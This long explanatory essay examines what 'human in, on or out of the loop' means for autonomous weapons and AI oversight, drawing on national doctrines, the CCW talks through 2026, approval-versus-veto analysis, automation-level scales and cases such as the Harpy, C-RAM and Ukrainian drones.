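Heyns also referred his readers to a 2011 British defence paper on unmanned aircraft, which defined autonomy much more narrowly than the Americans did. The Ministry of Defence called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action accordingly. It called any system that followed rules, however complicated, "automated". British doctrine of 2017 kept this definition and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Hardly any machine of the time could be said to understand intent, so this statement ruled out very little. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

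One of Heyns's examples shows how much depends on the definition. Taranis, a prototype British jet-powered combat drone, could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it. In that role it had a human in the loop. Heyns added that it could defend itself against enemy aircraft, but did not mention authorisation for that.

In June 2022 the ministry published a policy on military AI that instead called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. In loop terms, the first puts a human on the loop, and the second can leave the human out of it. The British policy accepts either, depending on the circumstances, and does not require a human to approve each attack.

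### "In the loop" for nuclear weapons

American officials have used the phrase more readily about nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The promise covers more than firing. A computer that searches radar data for signs of an incoming attack helps inform the President, so if its work counts as critical, a person has to be involved there too. But the review did not specify what this person does. An officer who confirms each warning before passing it on would satisfy the wording, and perhaps so would one who watches the screen and can object.

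That summer the United States, Britain and France had made nearly the same promise in a joint paper for the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the paper promised "human control and involvement" instead of a human "in the loop". The three governments evidently thought the two phrases interchangeable, or thought the plainer one better suited to an international text. Later statements have also avoided the word "loop". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress wrote into law, as a statement of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the President's nuclear decisions. That wording is closer to the "affirmative human decision" of the 1980s law on missile defence than to "in the loop".

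A human "in the loop" is easier to promise for nuclear weapons because only one person may order a launch, and nobody expects a nuclear war to consist of thousands of small engagements that each need a decision. Officials can therefore accept a human in the loop for nuclear weapons and, without contradicting themselves, reject one for a gun that shoots down rockets.

### Civilian guidance adds new prepositions

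Outside the armed forces, the three categories were also used to classify software. In April 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which use "in the loop" to mean that a human can intervene in every decision cycle. The experts wrote that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In the guidelines, a human "on the loop" can intervene while engineers design the system and monitors it in operation. This is quite different from the military meaning, in which a soldier can stop the weapon.

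The experts also added a third arrangement, "human in command", in which a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. This resembles Heyns's wider loop, but the experts gave the person continuing duties, while Heyns only described what would be left for people to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not cover military systems, requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems but does not mention the loop in that rule.

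Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, uses the term human "over the loop" instead of "on the loop". This person monitors the system, can take over if something unexpected happens, and can adjust it while it runs. The framework's example is a driver using satellite navigation, who picks one of the suggested routes and changes it if there is a traffic jam. Because the driver chooses the route and steers the car throughout, the example is closer than the definition to a human who approves the system's decisions. Singapore advises companies to choose among the categories based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A shop's product recommendations can run with nobody in the loop, while a medical diagnosis may need a doctor's decision.

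### Geneva settles on judgement and control

The diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were best placed to make the three categories official, but did not adopt them. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which refer to human responsibility and to "human-machine interaction" at various stages of a weapon's life. They may have avoided the three categories because "the loop" describes control over a single attack, while human involvement may begin years earlier, when the weapon is designed.

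The campaigners also moved away from the terms. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) defined its subject as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, a majority of countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, but CCW decisions need consensus, and Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking the negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten days of further talks in 2022.

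In 2023 the members gave the experts the firmer task of formulating by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft and revised it after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks.

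The draft characterisation does not match any one of the three categories. It excludes weapons that need approval for each attack. It appears to include weapons that run by themselves, whether or not a person is watching, since a watcher intervenes only if something goes wrong. It also includes a weapon whose operator draws a box on a map and orders the destruction of any tank in it, because the draft says that a human who sets the parameters of the target does not take the weapon out of the characterisation. This provision was added to address a concern about the word "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, explains that some delegations feared adding the word would narrow the definition, since a state could claim that whoever described the target in advance had identified it.

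What the draft requires of people is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The qualifier is the one in the British policy of 2022, though that may be coincidence. According to the draft, states should provide this control through measures such as these:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself
- a bar on the system significantly changing the parameters of its own mission without human intervention
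- a way to deactivate the weapon in good time, "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or deactivates itself
- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations

An army might send a drone to search an empty stretch of desert for radar sets for two hours. The drone may attack no more than three, and it destroys itself when the time is up. Nobody approves its attacks, and nobody watches it or can recall it. Under the 2012 definitions the human is out of the loop, but the drone might well satisfy the draft, because humans control it through limits fixed before launch. The "and/or" makes even a stop button optional. If another army had a tired operator approve each attack, with no limits on area or number, a human would be in the loop but the weapon would fail much of the draft's list.

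Reaching Critical Will reports that the chair also moved the requirement for human judgement and control from the draft's part on existing humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move could suggest that the requirement would be new, which several governments did not want. At the closing session in September 2026, according to a transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that the words set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not call for constant direct control.

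Before that session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked states not to weaken the characterisation or reduce its scope. Docherty, who had defined the three loop terms in 2012, also attended. In her statement of 1 September, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". The phrase "control and human judgment" could include control that no human exercises, such as a timer or a geographical limit built into the software. Türkiye and the chair both used that word order when describing the result, so the adopted text seems to use it too.

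The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair described their agreed elements to a preparatory meeting the following week. The elements include a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and measures on risk and accountability.

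Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the last night's bargaining removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law, which excluded the human rights law that Heyns had relied on and that covers police as well as armies. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Removing "design" takes away an explicit duty to think about control before the weapon exists, though this may matter less than it appears, because an operator can only use a stop function that the designers put there.

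Governments that otherwise disagree can support the word "control". At the preparatory meeting, Austria pressed for a treaty and wanted humans always to remain in control. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but it also called human control important and wanted each state to choose the form. Washington sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. If the demand had been for human approval of every attack, these governments would have had to accept or reject it.

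The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, but a majority was again not enough. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. After some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference agreed that the experts would "develop" an instrument.

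They have two years and, Anews reports, may also recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the outcome fell short of repeated appeals by the UN and humanitarian organisations. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the way to a legally binding instrument was "still open".

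## Approval and veto: the line between in and on the loop

The diplomats in Geneva could leave "control" undefined, but whoever builds a weapon's firing controls has to settle what the weapon does when its operator does nothing. If it holds its fire, it needs the operator's approval, and a human is in the loop. If it attacks, the operator has only a veto, and a human is on the loop. The two arrangements give different results only when the operator fails to answer:

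| The operator | Human in the loop (approval) | Human on the loop (veto) |
|---|---|---|
| agrees | The weapon attacks. | The weapon attacks, and would have done so anyway. |
| objects | The weapon does not attack. | The weapon does not attack, if the objection arrives in time. |
| is silent | The weapon does not attack. | The weapon attacks. |
| loses the data link | The weapon does not attack, unless the operator had already approved. | The weapon attacks, unless its designers made it stop when the link fails. |

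A silent operator may be asleep, busy with another weapon, unable to decide, or dead.

Suppose that a weapon proposes 100 targets in one night. The operator accepts 60, refuses 20 and never gets round to the other 20. If the weapon needs approval, it makes 60 attacks. If the operator has a veto, it makes 80, because the unanswered proposals go ahead. With the human out of the loop it makes 100. In general, if there are *n* proposals and the operator refuses *r* and leaves *u* unanswered, the weapon makes *n* − *r* − *u* attacks under approval, *n* − *r* under a veto, and *n* with nobody involved. Approval therefore prevents exactly *u* more attacks than a veto does. (This assumes that the operator would give the same answers under both arrangements, which is doubtful, since someone who knows that the weapon will wait may take longer to think.)

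Operators might not be able to tell from the screen which arrangement they are working under. A display might show a target, buttons marked "yes" and "no", and a ten-second countdown. If the weapon abandons the target when the countdown ends, each attack needs the operator's approval. If it fires, the operator has a veto, and pressing "yes" just makes it fire a few seconds sooner.

### Gates and switches

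In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) turn this difference into a pair of definitions. They think the spatial metaphor "obscures more than it reveals" and propose defining the terms by cause and effect instead. They write about AI systems in general and mention weapons only in a footnote, but the definitions apply easily to weapons.

A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. Consulting someone is not enough. A sergeant who is shown a target for comment is not in the loop if the weapon fires regardless of the reply.

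A human is on the loop if the process always produces a decision when nobody interferes, but the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch.

A supervisor who watches an attack, judges it acceptable and does not intervene is harder to classify, because this looks like approval. Baum and Laux say it depends on whether the attack needed the supervisor's endorsement. If it did, the supervisor is in the loop, however routine the sign-off. Otherwise, the watching made no difference to that attack, but they still see a point in it because the supervisor would have stopped a bad attack, and this readiness is much of what effective oversight consists of.

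The second definition sets a low bar, since any possible way of intervening is enough. Someone who watches a hundred armed drones and might manage to stop one of them is on the loop. Baum and Laux accept this because they use the definitions only to describe a person's position. They treat whether the person has the capacity, information and authority to make that position effective as a separate question. Human Rights Watch combined the two questions in 2012 by counting weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop. Baum and Laux would classify such a weapon as on the loop but inadequately supervised.

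Some weapons would fit neither definition. Suppose a gun fires by itself at anything its software rates as at least 95 per cent likely to be a rocket, and asks the operator about everything else. The operator doesn't approve every shot, but has more than a veto because the gun sometimes waits for approval. Baum and Laux would presumably divide the gun's work into two processes, as they do with a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. This works, but a general who says that the gun has "a human in the loop" is then describing only part of what it does.

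### Level 5 and level 6

Engineers already had a more detailed way to describe the division of work between people and computers. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale, based on one that Sheridan had co-written in 1978. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The researchers proposed rating a system separately on how it gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out, so a system could be highly automated in one respect and barely automated in another.

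At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux point out that this changes the kind of role the human has, although on the scale it is only one step of nine and a small increase in the machine's authority.

At level 4 the computer suggests one action and leaves the human to carry it out, so moving to level 5 saves the human some work. At both levels nothing happens if the human ignores the suggestion, but at level 6 the computer acts on it anyway.

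By the same reasoning, another break comes after level 6. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, who can no longer stop that action. For weapons, this is roughly where "on the loop" becomes "out of the loop" in the 2012 sense, although Baum and Laux would still count some kinds of later correction as on the loop.

The scale is still useful, because a designer deciding how much work to hand over to a computer needs a ranking. Baum and Laux describe their own scheme as complementary to such scales.

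### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, applied the idea of levels to weapons. The roboticist, whose distinction between automatic and autonomous machines had helped the campaigners in 2012, drew on psychological research about human decisions and proposed to classify weapons by levels of supervisory control instead of calling them autonomous or semi-autonomous. He had five levels:

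1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Of the five levels, 1, 2 and 3 count as "in the loop" because nothing happens until a person acts. Level 4 puts the human on the loop, and level 5 leaves the human out of it. The step from level 3 to level 4 is the same as the step from 5 to 6 on the engineers' scale.

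Of the three "in the loop" levels, Sharkey considered level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person really deliberated about the choice. He rejected level 3 because people tend to accept what a computer proposes (automation bias). For him the more important line was therefore within the "in the loop" category, and a government that promises "a human in the loop" could be promising either the arrangement he most wanted or one he thought unacceptable.

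The line between levels 3 and 4 still matters, even if Sharkey is right about the psychology. If an exhausted operator stops responding, the attacks stop at level 3 but continue at level 4.

### Guns that can change sides

South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun would no longer have a human in the loop if someone switched it to its reported automatic mode. The journal article that Human Rights Watch quotes doesn't make clear whether a soldier could still stop the gun in this mode. If so, the soldier would be on the loop, and if not, out of it. The gun, its sensors and the soldier at the screen would look the same in each case. An inspector who visited while the gun was set to wait for commands would learn little about which mode it was in the week before. For a weapon like this, whether a promise to keep a human in the loop is kept depends on who may change the setting, and when.

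Israel's Sentry Tech guns, on the border with Gaza, raise the same problem. Soldiers at a distant post study the sensor data and decide whether to fire. A division commander told Defense News that the army would have to keep the man in the loop "at least in the initial phases of deployment", which suggests he thought this might change.

Published descriptions conflict over the C-RAM, the American gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like approval. Peter Singer, who writes about robotic warfare, claimed that the operator "really only exercises veto power" and has about half a second to use it. Both descriptions could be true if the gun has two modes, or if "certify" refers to something the operator does before the shells arrive. Otherwise one of them is wrong, and finding out which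 requires knowing what the gun does if nobody touches the controls.

A defensive gun may fire too late if its operator must approve each shot, which is a good reason to give the operator a veto instead. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, recommends a response to an operator, who must almost immediately decide whether to give the command to fire. If the operator hesitates, the rocket gets through and may kill the people that the system protects. But with a veto, an operator who fails to intervene lets the weapon make an attack it should not have made. Missing a shell is probably the worse failure over a base under mortar fire, while a mistaken shot may be worse near an airport.

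### Command by negation

Navies had an arrangement like the veto long before autonomous weapons. Under what the US Navy calls "command by negation", a senior commander lets subordinates act on their own initiative and steps in only to forbid something. The subordinates keep the commander informed, and the commander's silence counts as consent. A fleet defending itself against aircraft may work this way because the officer responsible for air defence can't wait for the admiral's permission each time.

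In Baum and Laux's terms, the admiral is on the loop. But if the air-defence officer must order each missile launch, that officer is in the loop for the same attack. So the label depends on which person it is applied to, and a navy could truthfully describe its arrangement either way.

Command by negation can also extend to machines. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships has a mode in which it fires at threats that meet preset criteria unless the crew stop it. Admirals have long allowed attacks by not forbidding them, but in those cases a trained officer has still looked at the radar picture and made a judgment about that aircraft. When Aegis fires in this mode, nobody has necessarily made a judgment about that target, although somebody did choose the criteria.

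### When the link fails

The last row of the table describes an everyday problem in Ukraine, where both sides jam drones' radio links. Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, which former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko described to Business Insider. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator finds the target, selects it and marks it for the guidance software. If the Russians then jam the command link, the drone continues towards the marked target.

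If jamming cuts a drone's link after the operator has approved the target, a human is still in the loop because of that approval. But the operator loses the veto that a working link provides in the last few seconds, and can no longer turn the drone away if a civilian car pulls up next to the target.

An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a more independent drone, which the operator guides to the target area. If contact fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself. If it then attacks without further approval, the human is in the loop until enemy jamming cuts the link, and out of it afterwards. The Pentagon's 2012 directive ruled out this behaviour for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The expert warned that a system error while a drone was flying 200 kilometres on its own could make it a threat to civilians or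 friendly troops.

The two best-known reports of 2026 are about drones that flew without a communications link. On 10 June New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about a test two years earlier. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Some later accounts are misleading. For example, Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", which sounds as if they had been jammed.

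Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) gives a fuller account of the interview. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and looked for targets. The military unit afterwards sent piloted drones to inspect the area and found that several soldiers and a truck had been hit. The claim may be true, but it relies on the word of Kokhanovskyy, a manufacturer who did not take part in the test. Nobody recorded the attacks, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test.

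The other case has better evidence, although most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times on a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Investigators concluded that software had guided it to its final target. The Russian drones they examined in the city had no antennas and carried a small Nvidia computer. The officials said the computer from the fatal attack held terrain images and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks. Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), says that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three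 people does not appear in the New York Times article.

If these accounts are right, every row of the table gives the same result for such drones once they are in the air. Whether the operator agrees, objects or does nothing, no command can reach the drone, so the human is out of the loop for any decision it makes after launch. In Zaporizhzhia, though, somebody had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Neither case involves a drone that lost its link in flight and then picked its own victim.

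### The operator who always says yes

In the arithmetic above, an operator who approves all 100 proposals leaves *r* and *u* at zero. Although a human is in the loop, the weapon makes 100 attacks, as it would with no operator. The same people die, but approval may delay the attacks a little and change who gets the blame.

Nobody could tell from the list of attacks whether the operator was careful. An operator who studies 100 good proposals and approves them all leaves the same record as one who clicks "yes" without looking. Their records would differ only if some proposals were bad, so an army could test its operators by slipping in false ones during exercises. Airports similarly insert images of guns and knives into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check.

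Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must approve every decision but rubber-stamps them is not an overseer. By their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared and able to consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may therefore provide better protection than a careless one who must approve every decision. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many read as a demand for a human in the loop. Baum and Laux think the AI Act may protect people better because it requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

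They also see a conflict of interest in asking one person to do both jobs. Somebody who has to approve attacks for the weapon to work is part of the process and may lose the distance needed to judge it. If an army can't spare a second person at the controls, the extra layer of oversight Baum and Laux suggest would have to be somebody elsewhere who reviews the pattern of decisions and might notice, for example, that an operator has approved 400 proposals in a row.

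### What a veto needs besides a button

A veto depends on equipment and an organisation, as well as on the operator's time and information. It has to reach the weapon over a working link, which the enemy has every reason to jam. A refusal to approve needs no link, since silence has the same effect.

Designers can reduce this problem by having the control station send the weapon a regular automatic signal and making the weapon hold its fire when the signal stops. Some trains have a similar device that applies the brakes if the driver releases a pedal. The operator would still be on the loop, because the weapon would attack if the link worked and the operator did nothing. However, the enemy could stop the weapon from firing by jamming the link, and vulnerability to jamming is what leads armies to want more autonomy.

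The operator also needs the authority to veto an attack. If a corporal at the screen has to telephone a captain before pressing the stop button, the veto belongs to the captain, who may not be watching. Standing orders would have to let the corporal stop an attack first and explain afterwards.

Finally, the operator must be able to use the veto without being punished for it. Singer wrote that few C-RAM operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment, and fear of blame gives them another reason not to. If an operator wrongly stops the gun, a shell may land on the base and everyone will know who stopped it, whereas if the operator wrongly lets it fire, people may blame the software. The imbalance can be worse in an attack on a suspected enemy, because once the operator has called it off there may be no way to prove that the target was a civilian. An army that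 asks operators to account for every veto, but never for an attack they allowed, teaches them not to use the veto.

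## Out of the loop, and which decision the loop surrounds

In June 2026, when Bloomberg asked about the new American doctrine on choosing targets, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The armed forces had approved the doctrine in April without announcing it, and its writers envisage systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors. The official didn't list the critical decisions. Ordering a strike is presumably one, but choosing which of two tanks to hit first may not be. Without mentioning a loop, the official also made a clearer promise that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

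Using a weapon involves many decisions, and people make at least some of them for every existing weapon. Asking whether a human approves an attack or can only veto it assumes that everyone knows which decision is meant. Critics of the vocabulary conclude that a label such as "out of the loop" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which decision it refers to.

### One drone, many decisions

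Suppose an army sends out an armed drone to hunt for howitzers. Its software finds a battery of four and asks the operator to approve the group. It then attacks the guns in an order of its own choosing, and the operator has five seconds to cancel each attack. People and software make at least these decisions between them:

| The decision | Who or what makes it | The human's place |
|---|---|---|
| Design: what the software will recognise as a howitzer | Engineers, years earlier | In the loop |
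| Campaign: to destroy the enemy's artillery this month | A general | In the loop |
| Mission: to send this drone over this valley for an hour | A battalion commander | In the loop |
| Group of targets: to attack this battery | The software proposes it and the operator approves | In the loop |
| One target: to attack the left-hand gun first | The software, unless the operator cancels | On the loop |
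| One shot: when to release the missile, and which part of the gun to hit | The software | Out of the loop |

Every row describes the same drone on the same afternoon. The army's spokesman could truthfully say that a human is in the loop, and a campaigner could truthfully answer that no human decides when the drone fires.

The top and bottom rows don't help much in classifying weapons. If the decision is each shot, even an old machine gun has the human out of the loop for most of its bullets, because the gunner fires many rounds with one squeeze of the trigger. A human is in the loop for every weapon if the decision is the design or the campaign. Most of the argument is therefore about the rows in between. The word "attack" doesn't settle which of those rows to use, because in law an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, and the strike on the battery could count as one attack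 or as four.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Dutch government by its advisory bodies on international affairs (AIV) and public international law (CAVV), defines "the loop" as the process of selecting and engaging targets. By this definition, an aircraft that refuels itself does not put anyone out of the loop. But a person can select a target either by pointing at one object or by describing a kind of object and leaving the weapon to find one. As a rough test, if only one object could have become the target under the order given, a person picked it.

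### Four weapons

With a fire-and-forget missile, a person normally chooses the target shortly before impact, and the missile calculates its own route. A November 2024 essay in Providence, an American journal on religion and foreign policy, describes the steps for the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot's radar picks up an aircraft, and the pilot establishes by various means that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how best to intercept it.

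AIV and CAVV classify such missiles as in-the-loop weapons even though nobody can call one back after launch. The latest Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators can redirect in flight, is in the same class. The two councils evidently gave more weight to who had picked the target than to whether anyone could still stop the attack.

The label also depends on how the pilot uses the missile. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and a different aircraft could be in the way when the seeker switches on. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive gives fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as examples of semi-autonomous weapons. This classification applies only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker finds only what the operator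 selected. A pilot who fired the same missile into a patch of sky without identifying anyone would be choosing only a region and leaving the missile to select the aircraft, which would put the human out of the loop for target selection. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile is also known as fire-and-forget, but it can search an area for armoured vehicles, and AIV and CAVV listed it among weapons that share most features of the out-of-the-loop class.

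The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a ground-launched munition that can circle over an area for hours. When it detects a radar signal that meets its programmed criteria, it attacks the source. A commander chooses the area and the time, and somebody sets the criteria, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, observed that people decide only whether to launch it, which is not "a targeting judgment". Any matching radar that transmits in the area while the Harpy is circling could become the target, including one that enemy soldiers drive in after the launch and park beside a school.

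People who broadly agree on how the Harpy works have still classified it in opposite ways. For AIV and CAVV in 2015 it was the main example of a weapon already in service with the human out of the loop. Tan thinks that it was arguably an autonomous weapon from the early 1990s. But Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had even left the drawing board, so they presumably did not count it. (Michael Schmitt taught law at the US Naval War College, and Jeffrey Thurnher is the Army lawyer whose remark about rubber stamps Human Rights Watch had cited.)

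In its publicity, the Harpy's manufacturer calls the weapon "fire and forget" and says that it "operates autonomously". In June 2015 emails cited by Saxon, however, the company's press office asserted that "target acquisition" always has a man in the loop, and that no current system has a loitering mode. The first assertion might be defensible if "target acquisition" includes the staff work that suggested there were radars in the area. The second contradicts the company's own publicity, in which the Harpy loiters for many hours.

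Loose definitions add to the confusion. AIV and CAVV defined in-the-loop weapons as those that engage individual targets "or specific types of targets" that a human has selected. Enemy radars are a type of target, so this wording would put the Harpy in the loop, although the councils classed it as out of the loop. Schmitt and Thurnher's definition of semi-autonomous weapons has the same effect because it includes "categories of targets", as did Human Rights Watch's 2013 definition, which included "types of targets". The current American directive avoids this problem by excluding types of target from its "specific target groups".

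A landmine is much simpler than a Harpy. A soldier buries and arms it, and from then on it explodes under whatever presses on it hard enough, whether the next morning or thirty years after the war. The soldier chooses exactly where the explosion will be but has hardly any say in whom it kills, and that one decision covers everyone who ever walks there. Nobody approves the explosion or can stop it, so under the 2012 definitions the human is out of the loop, if a mine can be said to select targets at all. Someone could object that the victim does the selecting by stepping on it. The Pentagon avoids the question because its directive does not apply to mines.

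Some mines can fall into either category, depending on how they are triggered. The American Claymore sprays steel balls from above the ground. A soldier can fire it with a hand-held switch on seeing an enemy, which puts a human in the loop, or rig it to a tripwire, which leaves the human out of the loop. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines makes the same distinction without using the term "loop". It bans mines designed to explode from a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that a soldier detonates on command.

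The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to a "specific target group", which is somewhere between one aircraft and every radar in a valley. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. A human has selected the group at launch, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks, and that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

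The selection quickly loses its precision. A tank moving across country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so after that delay each tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area is π(*vt*)², where *v* is the tank's speed and *t* the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area. Other tanks may be in the circle, and software that recognises tanks cannot tell which ones belonged to the formation unless a sensor has followed them all the way. The commander selected perhaps ten particular tanks, but the swarm is now in effect attacking any tank in the circle, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definitions.

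### The wider loop

In all four cases a person decided to launch or lay the weapon, and other people had built it to react to certain things. Heyns called this human part the "wider loop" in 2013. Some argue on this basis that no weapon is truly out of the loop, because software only follows rules that people wrote, and a person decides when and where to let it do so. On this view a human still makes the decision to use force, just earlier.

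Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", since somebody has to program it and an operator has to decide to use it in a particular place. By choosing where to send a weapon, a commander can distinguish between civilians and soldiers even if the weapon cannot. They argued that such a weapon could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, because there would be no civilians there to endanger.

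However, they did not conclude that a human is always in the loop. They kept full autonomy as a separate category, defined as the ability to identify, target and attack "without human interface". They also predicted that the United States would probably discard "its practice of keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting decisions", because operators are expensive, enemies can jam the links, and people may be too slow. This prediction would make no sense if launching a weapon were enough to put a human in the loop.

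AIV and CAVV relied more heavily on the wider loop, which covers the whole targeting process. They distinguished it from a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages its target. NATO's version of the targeting process has six steps, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. The councils wrote that humans play a crucial role in the wider loop even when they are out of the narrow one. They argued that the weapon "does not make any decisions", because it acts on human rules and sensor signals, and that people make the definitive decision to use force when they deploy and activate it. They concluded that anyone judging human control should look at the entire targeting process. But they too kept the out-of-the-loop category, and even defined autonomous weapons by it. They used a separate term, "beyond the wider loop", for humans excluded from the targeting process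 altogether.

According to the Dutch councils, a commander launching the weapon would have to know how likely it is to misread its sensors and whether its criteria leave room for false targets. The commander would need more detailed information than for an ordinary weapon. An operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, would not be exercising meaningful control.

In March 2016 the Dutch government adopted the argument. It stressed that humans program the features of the targets and decide on the weapon's use, although they cannot intervene afterwards. The GreenLeft party objected in parliament that ministers were settling for control "in the wider loop" and should demand at least control "on the loop". The government answered that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if armies use them responsibly, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous"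 weapons, which are under no human control.

The main reply to the argument is that the wider loop includes every weapon, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. People fire AMRAAMs, launch Harpies and bury mines, so all three weapons have a human in the wider loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, put the Dutch approach among the "overly permissive" attempts to define human control and called it "largely unhelpful". They also thought it was a mistake to look for one formula that suits all weapons and all uses. The councils expected weapons beyond the wider loop only in the distant future, so a promise to stay inside it would not have ruled out anything an army could buy in 2015.

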